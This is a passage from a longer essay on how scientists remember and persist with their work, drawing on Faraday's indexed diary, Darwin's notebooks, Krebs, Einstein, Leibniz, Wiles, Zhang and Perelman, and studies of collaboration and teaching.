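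Faraday took more than ten years to settle on a way of keeping this record. He dated the entries in his first laboratory notebook, from 1820, but moved back and forth in it by topic. He kept separate "idea books" for speculations and possible experiments. He left these undated, with blank spaces, and changed some entries long after writing them. In 1831 he began a strictly chronological series, and tried and dropped several numbering schemes. On 25 August 1832 he started again at 1, and continued that sequence to entry 16,041 on 6 March 1860.

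An entry's number helps only if you already know it, so Faraday wrote headings on slips of paper about one centimetre high and ten wide, such as "galvanometer suspension to revolve, 15476". Other slips held ideas for experiments. He pasted many of the slips onto larger sheets by topic, and made broader lists that referred to whole categories. He compiled this index as he went along, not late in life as an editor of his diary assumed. Some of the paper has dated watermarks, and the dates closely follow those of the entries.

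Faraday's diary and sorted slips somewhat resemble the brain's two learning systems. He recorded each experiment once in the diary and kept it separate from the others, as the hippocampus does with experiences. Sorting the slips let him bring together what many experiments had in common, as the neocortex does, but he could also undo the sorting and try another, which the neocortex can't do.

An unfinished paper shows him doing this. In 1845 Faraday had found that a magnet makes a needle of bismuth or glass turn at right angles to the line between its poles, whereas an iron needle lines up with them. He wanted to know whether this much weaker force also falls with the square of the distance. Between July and November 1852 he refined a very sensitive balance to measure it, and wrote nearly a thousand diary entries about the work. In the draft, he described the balance on the right-hand pages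 and pasted slips on the facing left-hand pages. The slips refer to some 200 entries or series of entries, mostly out of chronological order, so he seems to have used them to reorganize the diary material into an explanation.

He used far fewer slips in the introduction, presumably because he knew the theory well enough to write without them. He could rely on an expert's retrieval structures there, and he needed the slips for material where he had not yet built any.

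The article Faraday published in 1853 is very different. In the draft he had claimed that every substance of the bismuth kind has its own characteristic "magnetic capacity", but in print he treated the question as unsettled. He also cut a long account of calibration to one paragraph, perhaps because the physicist John Tyndall had already published similar work. There must have been at least one draft in between that has not survived, so even his exceptionally full record has a gap where he changed his mind.

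### What Darwin wrote and what he read

Charles Darwin began his notebooks on the transmutation of species (evolution) in July 1837. The psychologist Howard Gruber studied them in *Darwin on Man* (1974) and found that Darwin arrived at natural selection gradually. Before writing about Thomas Malthus's essay on population in late September 1838, Darwin had spent more than a year proposing theories, dropping some and keeping parts of others, such as the idea that species branch like a tree. Several entries from that period came close to natural selection. In his autobiography, however, Darwin recalled reading Malthus in October 1838 and seeing at once how natural selection could form new species.

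In December 1856, while writing a long book on species, Darwin went through these notebooks again and cut out the pages he still found useful. This let him reuse the notes, but it left gaps in the notebooks, and historians later had to find the missing pages among his other papers.

Darwin also listed the books he read from 1837 to 1860. Murdock, Allen and DeDeo (2015), in *Exploration and Exploitation of Victorian Science in Darwin's Reading Notebooks*, used the lists to measure how far he moved from one subject to another. They found the full text of 665 of the 687 English non-fiction books he mentioned. A program then sorted the vocabulary into 80 topics and described each book as a mixture of them. To compare a new book with earlier reading, they used a measure of surprise called the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

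D = Σ qᵢ log₂(qᵢ / pᵢ)

Here pᵢ is the share of topic i in the earlier reading, and qᵢ is its share in the new book. Suppose there are only two topics, and Darwin has just finished a book that is 90% geology and 10% economics. If the next book has the opposite proportions, its surprise is 0.1 × log₂(0.1/0.9) + 0.9 × log₂(0.9/0.1), or about 2.5 bits. Another book with the same proportions as the first would score zero.

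Murdock and colleagues compared each book Darwin read with the one before it and with the average of all his earlier reading, because the two comparisons can give different results. If he had alternated between geology and economics books for years, his past reading would be half geology and half economics. An economics book would then differ by 2.5 bits from the geology book before it, but by only about 0.5 bits from the average of his past reading.

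They then shuffled the list 1,000 times, never placing a book before its publication date. Darwin averaged 10.78 bits from one book to the next, against 11.41 for the shuffled lists, so he stayed with a subject somewhat more than chance would predict. He was far from consistent, since always choosing the most similar remaining book would have given an average of 2.11 bits. The table shows how his reading changed, in bits above or below the shuffled lists.

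| Darwin's main work | Surprise compared with the previous book | Surprise compared with all earlier reading |
|---|---|---|
| Results of the *Beagle* voyage, to 1846 | −0.68 | −0.09 |
| Barnacles, 1846 to 1854 | −0.96 | −0.06 |
| Species theory, 1854 to 1860 | +0.32 | +0.26 |

During the barnacle years Darwin read narrowly. Once he began to assemble his theory, he ranged more widely than if he had read the same books in random order. His reading order was also more surprising than their publication order, because he read works close together that had come out decades apart. In 1837 he read a new edition of Charles Lyell's geology, and the next year an 1803 edition of Malthus.

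Murdock and colleagues also searched for changes in Darwin's reading with a statistical model that used no dates from his life. Based on how surprising each book was compared with the previous one, the model placed a change at 16 September 1854, a week after Darwin recorded that he had begun sorting his notes on species. Despite this close match, the evidence for the change is thin. Adding a change of habit gives the model three more parameters, and under their penalty for extra parameters, a change is worth including only if it makes the data about 20 times as likely. The 1854 change makes the data only 14 times as likely. Another change, which the model found in May 1846 by comparing each book with all earlier reading, makes the data 479 times as likely.

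The measure describes what was in the books, which may differ from what Darwin took from them. It also leaves out his letters, his marginal notes, and his reading of fiction and foreign-language works. The reading list shows when he read Malthus, but only the transmutation notebooks show what he made of the essay.

### Krebs and the ornithine result

In 1931 biochemists knew that the body converts toxic ammonia into urea, but not how. Liver contains an enzyme that splits the amino acid arginine into urea and another amino acid, ornithine. This reaction could explain only a small part of the urea, because a person would need about 90 grams of arginine a day to produce the usual 30 grams.

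To test a compound, Hans Krebs and his doctoral student Kurt Henseleit shook thin slices of tissue with it in a nutrient solution for an hour. They then added an enzyme that breaks urea down into ammonia and carbon dioxide, and calculated the amount of urea from the rise in gas pressure. According to ChemistryViews, Krebs started without a working hypothesis, and the two men's notebooks record a large and varied series of compounds.

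On 26 October 1931 Krebs found that a mixture of amino acids with added ammonia produced more urea than either did alone. He then began adding all kinds of compounds to the ammonia. On 15 November, at the end of a long series of these tests, Henseleit tried ornithine, and urea production rose sharply. They did not immediately see what this meant. From 14 January 1932 they varied the amount of ornithine and found that one molecule was enough for 20 molecules of urea and that the process used up none of it, so ornithine had to be a catalyst. It takes up ammonia and carbon dioxide and becomes arginine, which then splits into urea and ornithine. Krebs sent off the full account in June.

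The result of 15 November stood out only when compared with the runs that used ammonia or ornithine alone, and the experiments that explained it began two months later. The written measurements preserved the comparison in the meantime. Krebs also kept such records in England, where he emigrated after the Nazis came to power. The National Archives' *Catalogue of the papers and correspondence of Sir Hans Adolf Krebs, FRS* says that his research notebooks record the citric acid cycle, which it describes as the most important discovery of his years in Sheffield. But a list of compounds and measurements rarely includes the reason for trying a compound.

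This has left room for disagreement about how Krebs reasoned. Herbert Simon and Deepak Kulkarni used his notebooks and interviews to model the discovery with a computer program called KEKADA. The program predicts a range for the result of each experiment (Kulkarni and Simon, 1990, *Experimentation in Machine Discovery*). If the predicted range is 2 to 10 units of urea and the result is 20, it drops its other goals and investigates the surprise. It may then try to make the effect larger, test related compounds, or leave out one ingredient at a time. That resembles what Krebs and Henseleit did between October and January. But Gerd Graßhoff, who proposed a different model of the discovery with a colleague named May, judged the program rather negatively. The notebooks show the order of the experiments far more clearly than Krebs's reasons for choosing them.

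### The equations Einstein gave up

Albert Einstein kept his Zurich notebook while looking for the field equations of general relativity, which relate the curvature of space and time to the energy and momentum of matter. He was working with the mathematician Marcel Grossmann, a former classmate. On page 26, according to Straumann, Einstein combined a trial equation with the conservation of energy and momentum and got unwanted third derivatives. On page 27, he wrote Grossmann's name next to an expression from a branch of mathematics he had not used on the earlier pages.

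With this new tool, Einstein soon came close to the right equations. Janssen and Renn (2004) report in *Untying the Knot* that he considered the field equations of general relativity about three years before he published them in November 1915. But he rejected them and settled on different ones in the spring of 1913.

Historians who have reconstructed the calculations disagree about why. Physicists can choose convenient coordinates for one check, such as whether the equations agree with Newton's theory when gravity is weak, without changing the theory. Most of the historians think that Einstein did not yet understand this and treated the choice of coordinates as a permanent restriction on his theory, which caused trouble elsewhere. The philosopher John Norton thinks that Einstein did understand it and made a different mistake. The notebook contains the calculations, but evidently no explanation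 clear enough to decide between the two accounts.

In November 1915 Einstein returned to the approach he had given up. According to the editors of the Collected Papers of Albert Einstein, he first went back to another candidate from the notebook. He reached the final equations later that month. In the first of his November papers, he recalled that he and Grossmann had abandoned this line of work "with a heavy heart". This doesn't prove that he reopened the notebook. A page of his 1914 article, cited in a footnote in the same paper, may have reminded him of the old calculation.

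The mathematician saw a written reason for each failure as protection against repeating it or abandoning a good idea forever. Einstein's case suggests that a written reason may not be enough to prevent the loss of a good idea. If he rejected the equations because of a mistake, a clear note of his reason would have preserved the mistake too, and would have helped him only if he had rechecked that reason.

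Historians have also used the notebook to correct Einstein's account of how he found the equations. In *Arch and scaffold* (2015), Janssen and Renn write that he often claimed in later life to have chosen the most mathematically natural candidate. His writings from the time don't support this.

### Leibniz's 100,000 snippets

The philosopher and mathematician Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz complained that within a few months he forgot almost everything he had done. His notes were so disorganized, and he had so little time to sort them, that he often had to redo work instead of looking for it.

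Leibniz had a method much like Faraday's. According to RWTH Aachen's *The Leibniz Puzzle*, he wrote notes on a large sheet, then cut it up to sort them by theme. But he never sorted many of them, and he left behind about 100,000 snippets, which researchers are now piecing together using AI. Harvard Library's *Notes and Philosophy* mentions that he also ended up with the cabinet in which the scholar Vincent Placcius had kept his notes in order. Lack of time was probably a bigger problem for Leibniz than lack of storage. Couturat (2014), in *The Logic of Leibniz*, describes how court duties and other pursuits constantly distracted him from his work on logic and metaphysics.

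Leibniz's notes survived, but he had no quick way to find the one he needed. Indexing takes time for every note, including the many that nobody will look at again, because the writer doesn't yet know which ones will matter. Still, it can take much less time than repeating the work. If Faraday had spent one minute indexing each of his 16,041 entries, he would have needed about 267 hours over 28 years. The index would have saved him time overall if it had prevented ten hours of repeated work a year.

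### Notebooks as evidence about thinking

Historians value notebooks because scientists tidy up their work when they publish it. In *Reworking the Bench*, edited by Holmes, Renn and Rheinberger, 15 historians study research notes from several centuries. One reviewer of the book called such notes indispensable for uncovering what articles and autobiographies conceal. Frederic Holmes, one of the editors, found that the chemist Antoine Lavoisier was far more hesitant in his notebooks than in public. In *Laboratory Notebooks*, Holmes (1990) used the records of Krebs and the physiologist Claude Bernard to argue that historians should follow how thought, observation and experiment affected one another over time, and need not isolate single moments of insight.

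The hard part of reading a research notebook is following the thought. Two researchers tried to divide a stretch of Faraday's record into mental steps. Independent coders agreed more than 90% of the time on where each step began and ended, but the researchers themselves agreed only about 60% of the time on what kind of operation a step was. Repeated attempts to improve the categories didn't raise their agreement, probably because classifying a step depended on knowing the physics and what Faraday was trying to do.

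These cases also cannot show how much the notebooks contributed to anyone's success. Historians study Faraday's and Darwin's records because both men made great discoveries and kept nearly everything. An equally careful note-taker who discovered nothing would attract less attention. Leibniz also accomplished a great deal even though his notes were in disorder.

### Is a notebook part of the mind?

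In *The Extended Mind* (1998), the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers argue that a notebook can be part of a person's mind. In their example, Inga hears about an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art, remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street, and goes there. Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease, always carries a notebook in which he writes down whatever he needs to know. He hears about the same exhibition, looks up the address, and goes. Most people would say that Inga believed the museum was on 53rd Street even before she recalled it. Clark and Chalmers say the same about Otto before he opens the notebook, because the entry plays the same role for him as the memory does for her.

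Clark and Chalmers don't claim this for every piece of paper. Otto's notebook qualifies because he always has it with him, can consult it easily, and automatically trusts what he finds there. He also accepted the information when he wrote it down, though they were less sure that this was necessary.

A research notebook can meet the first two conditions. It fits the condition of automatic trust less well, since the mathematician may reread a lemma because she doubts it. But she must still accept that she wrote the notes and had some reason to. Clive Wearing, the conductor with amnesia, could read his diaries but rejected the entries he did not remember writing, so they could not serve as his memory the way Otto's notebook serves as Otto's.

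The philosopher Robert Rupert objected that notebooks do not work like human memory. Learning a second list of word pairs makes people forget some of the first, but copying a second list into a notebook erases nothing. Defenders of Clark and Chalmers can reply that a notebook can play the same role as memory in guiding action without sharing every quirk of it.

A harder objection to answer is that notes help only a reader who still has the knowledge to interpret them. This problem isn't apparent in Otto's example, because almost anyone can use an address. Tweney ran into it when he photocopied all the diary entries listed on one of Faraday's index sheets and pasted them up in order. He learned very little from the result. The sheet made sense only when he read each entry together with those around it and with a broader view of the topic. Tweney had the same words as Faraday but lacked his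 memory of the experiments.

Clark and Chalmers could answer that memories in the head also depend on other knowledge. Inga's memory of the address would be useless if she didn't know how to get to 53rd Street. This reply is fair, so the objection does not prove that notebooks lie outside the mind. It does show that Faraday's memory for his research consisted of both his notebooks and his expertise, of which only the notebooks could outlast him.

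Even without an illness, the mathematician could lose part of that expertise by working in another field for ten years. If she then reopened her notebook, she could still follow and check the sentence about infinite area. But she might not remember what had worried her when she put a question mark beside one of the lemmas.

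## Mathematicians who worked alone for years

The mathematician could resume her problem after ten years if she had good notes, but notes would not give her the time or desire to work on it. Andrew Wiles, Yitang Zhang and Grigori Perelman each solved a famous problem after years of work that hardly anyone knew about. Wiles left the fullest record, including his failures.

### How Fermat's problem became respectable

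In 1637 Pierre de Fermat wrote in the margin of a book that the equation xⁿ + yⁿ = zⁿ has no solutions in positive whole numbers when n is greater than 2. He added that he had a marvellous proof, but the margin was too small for it. Wiles found the problem in a library book when he was ten and tried to solve it as a teenager and again as a student. He put it aside when he became a researcher because, as he explained in NOVA's *Solving Fermat*, the only available techniques were 130 years old and he could have spent years getting nowhere.

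He worked instead on elliptic curves, which are equations of the form y² = x³ + ax + b. For any prime number q, one can count the pairs of whole numbers x and y from 0 to q − 1 for which both sides of the equation leave the same remainder when divided by q. A curve is modular if a single, highly symmetrical function called a modular form predicts these counts for all but a few primes. Yutaka Taniyama and Goro Shimura conjectured that every elliptic curve with rational coefficients is modular.

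In 1985 Gerhard Frey noticed that a solution to Fermat's equation uᵖ + vᵖ = wᵖ would make the curve y² = x(x + uᵖ)(x − vᵖ) so strange that it should not be modular. Kenneth Ribet proved in the summer of 1986 that it could not be. To prove Fermat's Last Theorem, it was now enough to prove the conjecture that elliptic curves are modular for a large class of curves that included Frey's.

Wiles heard the news from a friend and started work on the conjecture at once. Most mathematicians thought it was out of reach, but it was central to modern mathematics, so partial results would be worth having even if he never proved Fermat's Last Theorem. He told Raussen (2016), in *Interview with Abel Laureate Sir Andrew Wiles*, that mathematicians could have ignored Fermat's problem almost forever but could not ignore the conjecture.

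### Five years to the turning point

The introduction to Wiles's (1995) *Modular elliptic curves and Fermat's Last Theorem* sets out the order in which the ideas for his proof came to him. This is still one man's recollection, but he wrote it soon after the events, whereas Poincaré waited nearly 30 years to describe the idea he had while boarding an omnibus.

He planned to match a curve with a modular form in stages. He would first find a form whose numbers agreed with the curve's up to a multiple of some prime p, then of p², then of p³, and so on. Suppose p is 3 and one of the curve's numbers is 4. A form with 1 in that place passes the first stage, because the two differ by 3, but it fails the second, because 3 is not a multiple of 9. Numbers that agree at every stage must be equal.

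Wiles began with p = 2, which would have been enough for Frey's curves. After several months he realised he could use 3 instead, because a theorem by Robert Langlands and Jerrold Tunnell already supplied the first stage. To get from each stage to the next, he tried Iwasawa theory, which he had studied since graduate school, but he could not make it work. He also adapted a technique from his own earlier research that brought in extra, "auxiliary" primes.

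In the late 1980s Wiles translated the problem into the language of rings, systems in which one can add, subtract and multiply, drawing on ideas that Barry Mazur had been developing. One ring describes the permitted ways of continuing from the first stage to the later ones. Another, called a Hecke ring, describes the continuations that come from modular forms. If the two rings are the same, every permitted continuation is modular. He wrote that for a long time this version looked no simpler than the old one.

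In the spring of 1991, Wiles made what he calls the key breakthrough in the whole proof. A paper by Ernst Kunz, which had struck him some years earlier, suggested a quantity that he could calculate for the Hecke rings. He already had another quantity in mind, and he learned from a paper by Jacques Tilouine that the two are equal for rings of an especially well-behaved type. He then saw that the converse also holds for the rings he was studying, so if the two quantities are equal, the ring must be of that type. He could now test whether his two rings were the same by comparing these quantities.

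He still needed an upper limit on one of the quantities. In August 1991 his former adviser, John Coates, told him about a new paper in which Matthias Flach took the first step towards constructing an Euler system. A complete Euler system would give the limit he needed. Wiles put auxiliary primes aside and worked on extending Flach's method, and by the autumn of 1992 he believed he had succeeded.

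That left some curves for which the first stage failed with the prime 3. In May 1993 he was glancing at a paper by Mazur when a sentence about a 19th-century construction caught his attention. He saw how to use it to pair each of these curves with another that his method could already handle and that had the same first stage for the prime 5. He could then start from 5 instead of 3. He worked on the details until tea time and forgot lunch.

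### The gap and the repair

By then Wiles had told two colleagues at Princeton: Nick Katz, who helped him check the proof, and later Peter Sarnak. According to NOVA's *The Proof* (1997), Wiles disguised the checking as a graduate course called "Calculations on Elliptic Curves". The students did not know what the calculations were for, and within weeks Katz was the only one left in the audience. He found no errors. Wiles announced the proof in Cambridge in June 1993.

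Katz spent July and August going through the manuscript line by line and emailed Wiles a question once or twice a day. One question seemed harmless, but Wiles sent two faxes in reply and neither satisfied Katz. By the autumn it was clear that the Euler system was incomplete. Katz exposed the flaw because he would not move on until he understood each line. Both men had missed it in the spring, so Wiles's secrecy was not the only reason it had gone unnoticed.

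Wiles spent the autumn trying to repair the Euler system construction, and in January 1994 his former student Richard Taylor joined him. They also tried a different argument based on the prime 2, but were stuck by the end of August. Taylor was still not convinced that the Euler system was beyond repair, so Wiles looked at it one last time, mainly to state precisely why it failed. On 19 September he suddenly saw that the approach he had dropped in 1991 would work.

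He describes this as a revelation, but his own account shows how much had changed since he dropped the old approach. He had first used auxiliary primes that are one less than a multiple of p, such as 5, 11 and 17 for p = 3. While trying to extend Flach's method in 1992, he noticed the importance of certain primes that are one more than a multiple of p, such as 7, 13 and 19. At the Cambridge conference, Ehud de Shalit told him about a result that de Shalit had obtained for such primes. In February 1994 Henri Darmon encouraged Wiles to explain part of the old approach, and when Wiles did so in a lecture, he switched to the new primes "almost unconsciously". In September he only had to add a way of combining these pieces, and he used the technique from his earlier research to do it.

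Ribet (1995) also traces the repair to an observation Wiles made early in his investigation. Wiles and Taylor checked the argument over the next few days, then published the missing step as a joint paper.

| Method | When Wiles used it | Where it came from | What became of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting from the prime 2 | 1986, and again in 1994 | His own first guess | Failed both times |
| Starting from the prime 3 | From about 1987 | Langlands and Tunnell's theorem | Kept |
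| Standard Iwasawa theory | Until 1991 | His training | Replaced |
| Auxiliary primes | Until 1991, and again from September 1994 | His earlier research | Completed the proof |
| Euler system | 1991 to 1994 | Flach's paper | Abandoned, but it led him to the new primes |
| Switching from 3 to 5 | From May 1993 | Mazur's paper | Kept |

The mathematician with the spikes wanted to remember why each attempt had failed in case the obstacle later disappeared. Wiles's obstacle did disappear. He found the repair while working out exactly why another method failed, and he could use it only because he still knew what had stopped him three years earlier.

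### What kept Wiles going

Wiles told NOVA that he thought about the problem from the moment he woke up until he went to sleep. When he was stuck, he walked by a lake with a pencil and paper in case he had an idea. He could relax only with his young children, who wanted stories and had no interest in Fermat. He compared the work to exploring a dark mansion, where he might spend six months stumbling around one room before he found the light switch.

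He was established enough to do this. He had been a professor at Princeton since 1982, according to the Abel Prize (2016), and was already known for work on elliptic curves and Iwasawa theory. He kept the project secret because he thought too many spectators would destroy his concentration. He said he had loved every minute of the first seven years, but he disliked the final year, when everyone was watching.

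According to NOVA, he spent the first two years looking for a strategy. Dividing the proof into stages gave him smaller goals, and when he reached one, he knew he was making progress. After the spring of 1991, for example, he could show for the first time that infinitely many essentially different curves were modular. He still could not be sure of finishing, because the methods he needed might not exist for another hundred years. In that case, he said, he would have been on the right track but "living in the wrong century".

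### Zhang and the gaps between primes

Yitang Zhang had far less security. Quanta Magazine's *After Prime Proof, an Unlikely Star Rises* (2015) describes how he finished his doctorate in 1991, could not find an academic job, and spent about seven years working odd jobs, including one at a friend's sandwich restaurant. In 1999 another friend helped him become a lecturer at the University of New Hampshire.

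The twin prime conjecture holds that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by 2, as 11 and 13 do. Nobody had managed to prove this even with some larger fixed number in place of 2. In April 2013, at age 58, Zhang submitted a proof that infinitely many pairs differ by less than 70 million. The referees confirmed it within three weeks.

Going by published dates, Zhang spent three or four years on bounded gaps between primes, not 20. He had turned to twin primes by 2009, according to Quanta, and Diverse: Issues In Higher Education dates his work on bounded gaps to 2010. A *New Yorker* profile, excerpted in *Where is the door?* (2015), quotes him as saying that for years he "didn't really keep up my dream in mathematics". He also worked on other problems. Wikipedia's *Yitang Zhang* lists a 2007 preprint on Landau–Siegel zeros, a different question, and another in 2022.

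No colleagues followed Zhang's work as he did it, but he knew the literature well. *Unheralded Mathematician Bridges the Prime Gap* describes his paper as showing "total command" of the latest research. A few years earlier, Daniel Goldston, János Pintz and Cem Yıldırım had shown that bounded gaps would follow from a slightly stronger version of a known theorem about how evenly primes are distributed. Zhang proved a version just strong enough. The Institute for Advanced Study's *Yitang Zhang's Spectacular Mathematical Journey* reports that James Maynard soon found a much more elementary proof. This suggests that the problem had become easier to solve than most experts realised.

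Zhang told Quanta Magazine that he had imagined solving a major problem since he was very young, and he described himself as self-confident. Both may have helped him persist. But he had the same ambition during his years of odd jobs, when he made little progress, so ambition was apparently not enough without time.

### Perelman and Hamilton's programme

The Poincaré conjecture holds that a finite three-dimensional space without edges is a sphere, however distorted, if every loop in it can shrink to a point. In the two-dimensional version, the surface of a football passes this test, but the surface of a bagel fails because a loop through the hole gets stuck. The Clay Mathematics Institute (2022) describes a century of attempts to prove or disprove the conjecture with topology, until Richard Hamilton introduced a new approach around 1982. He used an equation called the Ricci flow, which smooths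 out a space much as heat evens out in a sheet of metal.

Perelman learned about the obstacles from Hamilton. *Manifold Destiny* (Nasar and Gruber, 2006) reports that Perelman went to Hamilton's talks in the United States in the early 1990s, and that Hamilton answered his questions generously. As the flow smooths a space, some regions shrink into thin necks. Hamilton was more worried about another shape, the "cigar", which might prevent the space from ever becoming uniform. Perelman realised that one of his own theorems might help finish the proof if Hamilton could deal with the cigars.

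In 1995 Perelman turned down several job offers and went back to the Steklov Institute in St Petersburg. It paid him less than $100 a month, but he had few duties, lived with his mother, and told a friend he had saved enough to live on for the rest of his life. The same year, he read a new paper by Hamilton and saw no progress on the obstacles. He thought he had found a way around them, and in 1996 he wrote Hamilton a long letter, hoping to work together. "He did not answer," Perelman said. "So I decided to work alone."

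In November 2002, Grigori Perelman posted the first part of his proof of the Poincaré conjecture online, having shown it to nobody. He had proved that the singularities called cigars cannot occur, and that one can cut out the thin regions called necks and patch the edges. He worked alone partly by accident, since he had wanted a collaborator. He also started with a plan, because Hamilton had already reduced the conjecture to a few specific obstacles.

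Shing-Tung Yau, who had encouraged Hamilton's work, objected strongly to the article. Columbia Magazine reports that his attorney accused the article's writers of defamation. But that dispute does not cast doubt on what Perelman told the writers about his own work.

### Efforts that failed

Three successes cannot show that solitary persistence works, because people rarely write profiles of those who persisted and got nowhere. Nasar and Gruber say that mathematicians announced proofs of the Poincaré conjecture nearly every year for a century, and that most were merely embarrassing. Many attempts on Fermat's problem also failed. In the 19th century, Gabriel Lamé told the French Academy that he was about to prove it. Wiles explained to Raussen that attempts of this kind stalled because they relied on number systems in which a number can break into prime factors in more than one way.

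Hamilton is a more useful comparison because he worked on the same problem as Perelman with the same method, which Hamilton had invented. According to Yau, he worked on it for 25 years. He also held university posts and had Yau's encouragement, but Perelman saw no sign that Hamilton made progress after early 1992. Hamilton was less isolated than Perelman, so his case is weak evidence about solitude, but it shows that someone with time, motivation and a good plan can still get stuck.

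A long solitary effort can also end without agreement on whether it succeeded. In 2012 Shinichi Mochizuki of Kyoto University posted four papers, totaling more than 500 pages, in which he claimed to prove the abc conjecture, which concerns the prime factors of two numbers and their sum. He had developed the theory behind them largely alone over many years, and few people could follow it. In 2018 Peter Scholze and Jakob Stix spent several days discussing it with him and concluded that a crucial step did not hold. Mochizuki replied that they had misunderstood the theory. A journal where he was chief editor published the papers in 2021, but many number theorists still did not accept the proof.

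Wiles would have looked like a failure at the end of August 1994. He had spent eight years on Fermat's Last Theorem, had announced a proof that was wrong, and did not know how to repair it. His motivation, habits and post at Princeton would have been the same if he had given up that month.

### How solitary the work was

Wiles spent his days working "alone and in secret in the attic of his home", as Nautilus puts it, but he got many of his ideas while reading someone else's paper or talking to a colleague. He also gave part of the work to his student Ravi Ramakrishna, who took two years to finish it. Perelman seems to have been more isolated between 1996 and 2002, but he followed Hamilton's strategy and still gave seminars on Hamilton's papers. Afterwards, at least two teams spent years checking his proof. Most of the people who helped these men did so unknowingly, through published work.

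Secure time has fairly good support as an explanation. All three men had an income and were free to choose their problems when they did the work, and Zhang's career changed after he got a steady job. Daily habit is harder to judge because only Wiles described his in detail. A strong wish to solve a famous problem clearly mattered to Wiles and Zhang, but Perelman, who liked to work on several problems at once, said he "never set out to be the sole solver of the Poincaré".

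Manageable intermediate goals seem to have mattered more than a complete plan. Wiles replaced most of his methods along the way but kept the idea of proceeding in stages, while Perelman inherited a short list of obstacles. All three started after someone else had found a possible approach: Ribet in 1986, Hamilton in 1982, and Goldston and his colleagues in 2005. Wiles thinks nobody in the 19th century could have proved Fermat's Last Theorem his way, however long they worked, because too much of the necessary mathematics was missing.

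## Literature, collaborators and teaching

Wiles found many of the pieces he needed in conversations and in other people's papers. Most researchers depend on others more openly than he did. They argue with collaborators, teach and are taught, and read work by people they will never meet.

The cognitive scientist Edwin Hutchins developed the idea of distributed cognition, in which a group of people and their tools share the work of remembering and reasoning. His best-known example is the cockpit of an airliner. As a plane slows to land, the pilots have to extend parts of the wings at speeds that depend on the plane's weight. They look up the speeds on a card and slide small markers to those speeds on the rim of the airspeed dial. They then don't have to remember the numbers, because they can see when the needle reaches a marker. In *How a Cockpit Remembers Its Speeds* (1995), Hutchins argues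 that even complete knowledge of each pilot's abilities wouldn't be enough to work out how well the system performs.

The philosopher Ronald Giere applied the idea to science. He argued that a laboratory can produce a result that no member could have produced alone, but cautioned that this doesn't mean the laboratory has a mind that knows the result. Nancy Nersessian observed bioengineers at work, using methods she describes in *Why/How to Study Scientific Thinking*. In one laboratory, students tested living blood-vessel tissue in a device that pumped fluid past it. Each new student inherited the device, along with the design decisions of the students who had rebuilt it.

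### Laboratory meetings

The psychologist Kevin Dunbar recorded biologists at leading North American universities discussing their work. According to *How Scientists Build Models*, he found that they did much of their reasoning in weekly laboratory meetings. One person would supply a fact, another would draw a conclusion from it, and a third would object. Times Higher Education reports that he analysed conversations over six years, and that more than half of the experiments the scientists discussed had given unexpected results.

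Baker (1994) notes that in psychology experiments with science-like tasks, people often ignore findings that contradict their hypothesis. A meeting makes such findings harder to ignore. *how real science labs work* (2014), a blog post on Dunbar's research, lists three conditions under which he expected a scientist's ideas to change substantially: the result is surprising, the scientist believes it is not an error, and other members of the group challenge the scientist's interpretation.

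The challenge helps only if the others know different things. In laboratories where everyone had a similar background, people responded to a problem by adjusting the experiment, such as by raising the temperature or changing a concentration, until something worked. Dunbar thought this was because a group with identical knowledge can't suggest more analogies than one member could alone. This is plausible, but he observed only a few laboratories, all of them successful, and they differed in more than their members' backgrounds.

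A collaborator can also remember things that a researcher never writes down. If the mathematician with the spikes explains her lemma to a colleague, he may notice that she hurries over one step, pick up some of her distrust of the lemma, and ask about that step again months later.

### When a leading scientist dies

Good scientists tend to choose good collaborators, so a simple comparison can't show how much the collaboration itself contributes. Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang (2008), in *Superstar Extinction*, got around this by studying unexpected deaths. From a list of 10,349 elite life scientists, they picked 112 who had died suddenly between 1979 and 2003, aged 67 or younger and still active in research. They followed 5,267 of these scientists' co-authors, all faculty at American medical schools, and matched nearly every one with a similar scientist whose eminent co-author had not died.

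They counted each co-author's papers every year and weighted each paper by how often other articles cite its journal. Their model has the form

expected output = exp(βD + other terms)

where D is 0 before the death and 1 from the following year on. The other terms allow for the calendar year, the co-author's career stage and the fixed characteristics of each pair. They estimated β at −0.086, and exp(−0.086) is about 0.918, so output fell by 8.2%. Given the standard error of 0.025, the true fall probably lies between about 4% and 13%. When they left out papers written with the star, the fall was about 5%.

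The decline took three or four years to become statistically significant, and the co-authors never recovered. Grief or the disruption of current projects would probably have caused an immediate drop followed by a recovery. Most of the pairs weren't working together when the star died, since an average of nine years had passed since their last joint paper. As a check, Azoulay and colleagues assigned imaginary dates of death to the stars in the comparison group and found no effect.

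Co-authors at the star's institution lost no more than those elsewhere, but the quarter whose topics overlapped most with the star's lost more than the rest. The paper's text gives their loss as 12.2%, though its coefficients add up to about 17%, compared with about 6% for the other co-authors. Co-authors of stars with ties to the panels that award grants did not lose significantly more than others. Azoulay and colleagues conclude that the co-authors had lost a source of ideas, although they could not rule out that some stars had also helped by influencing journal editors.

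The stars had published an average of 139 papers each, and their co-authors could still read all of them. If reading could fully replace a living colleague, the deaths should have harmed the co-authors less. But a death also ends the supply of new ideas, so the study can't separate the value of what the star already knew from the value of the ideas the star would have had later.

The death of a leading scientist can also help a field. *Azoulay on Star Scientists* (2015) quotes a follow-up study in which, after a star died, the star's collaborators published much less in the affected fields, while other scientists published 8% more. The newcomers' papers were disproportionately likely to be highly cited. A close group of collaborators can apparently keep an approach going for too long, much as one person can stay fixated on a bad idea.

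### Graduate students who taught

Teaching passes on skills that are hard to learn from a paper, because a teacher can correct a student's attempts. It may also improve the teacher's own research, though many science faculties doubt this and encourage graduate students to teach as little as possible.

Feldon, Peugh and colleagues (2011), in *Graduate Students' Teaching Experiences Improve Their Methodological Research Skills*, tested this with 95 students in the first three years of graduate programmes at three American universities. Of these, 49 both taught and did research, and 46 only did research. Each student wrote a research proposal in the autumn and submitted a revised version in late spring. At least two raters scored every proposal on ten skills, including use of the literature, experimental design and data analysis.

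The students who taught improved more on two of the ten skills: framing testable hypotheses (p = 0.006) and designing experiments to test them (p = 0.002). The effects are 0.40 and 0.478 standard deviations in the text but 0.58 and 0.63 in the captions of the two graphs, with no explanation for the difference. Even on the lower figures, the average student who taught would do better than about two-thirds of those who didn't. A strict correction for testing ten skills requires a p-value below 0.005, so the result for experimental design remains significant, but the one for hypotheses narrowly misses.

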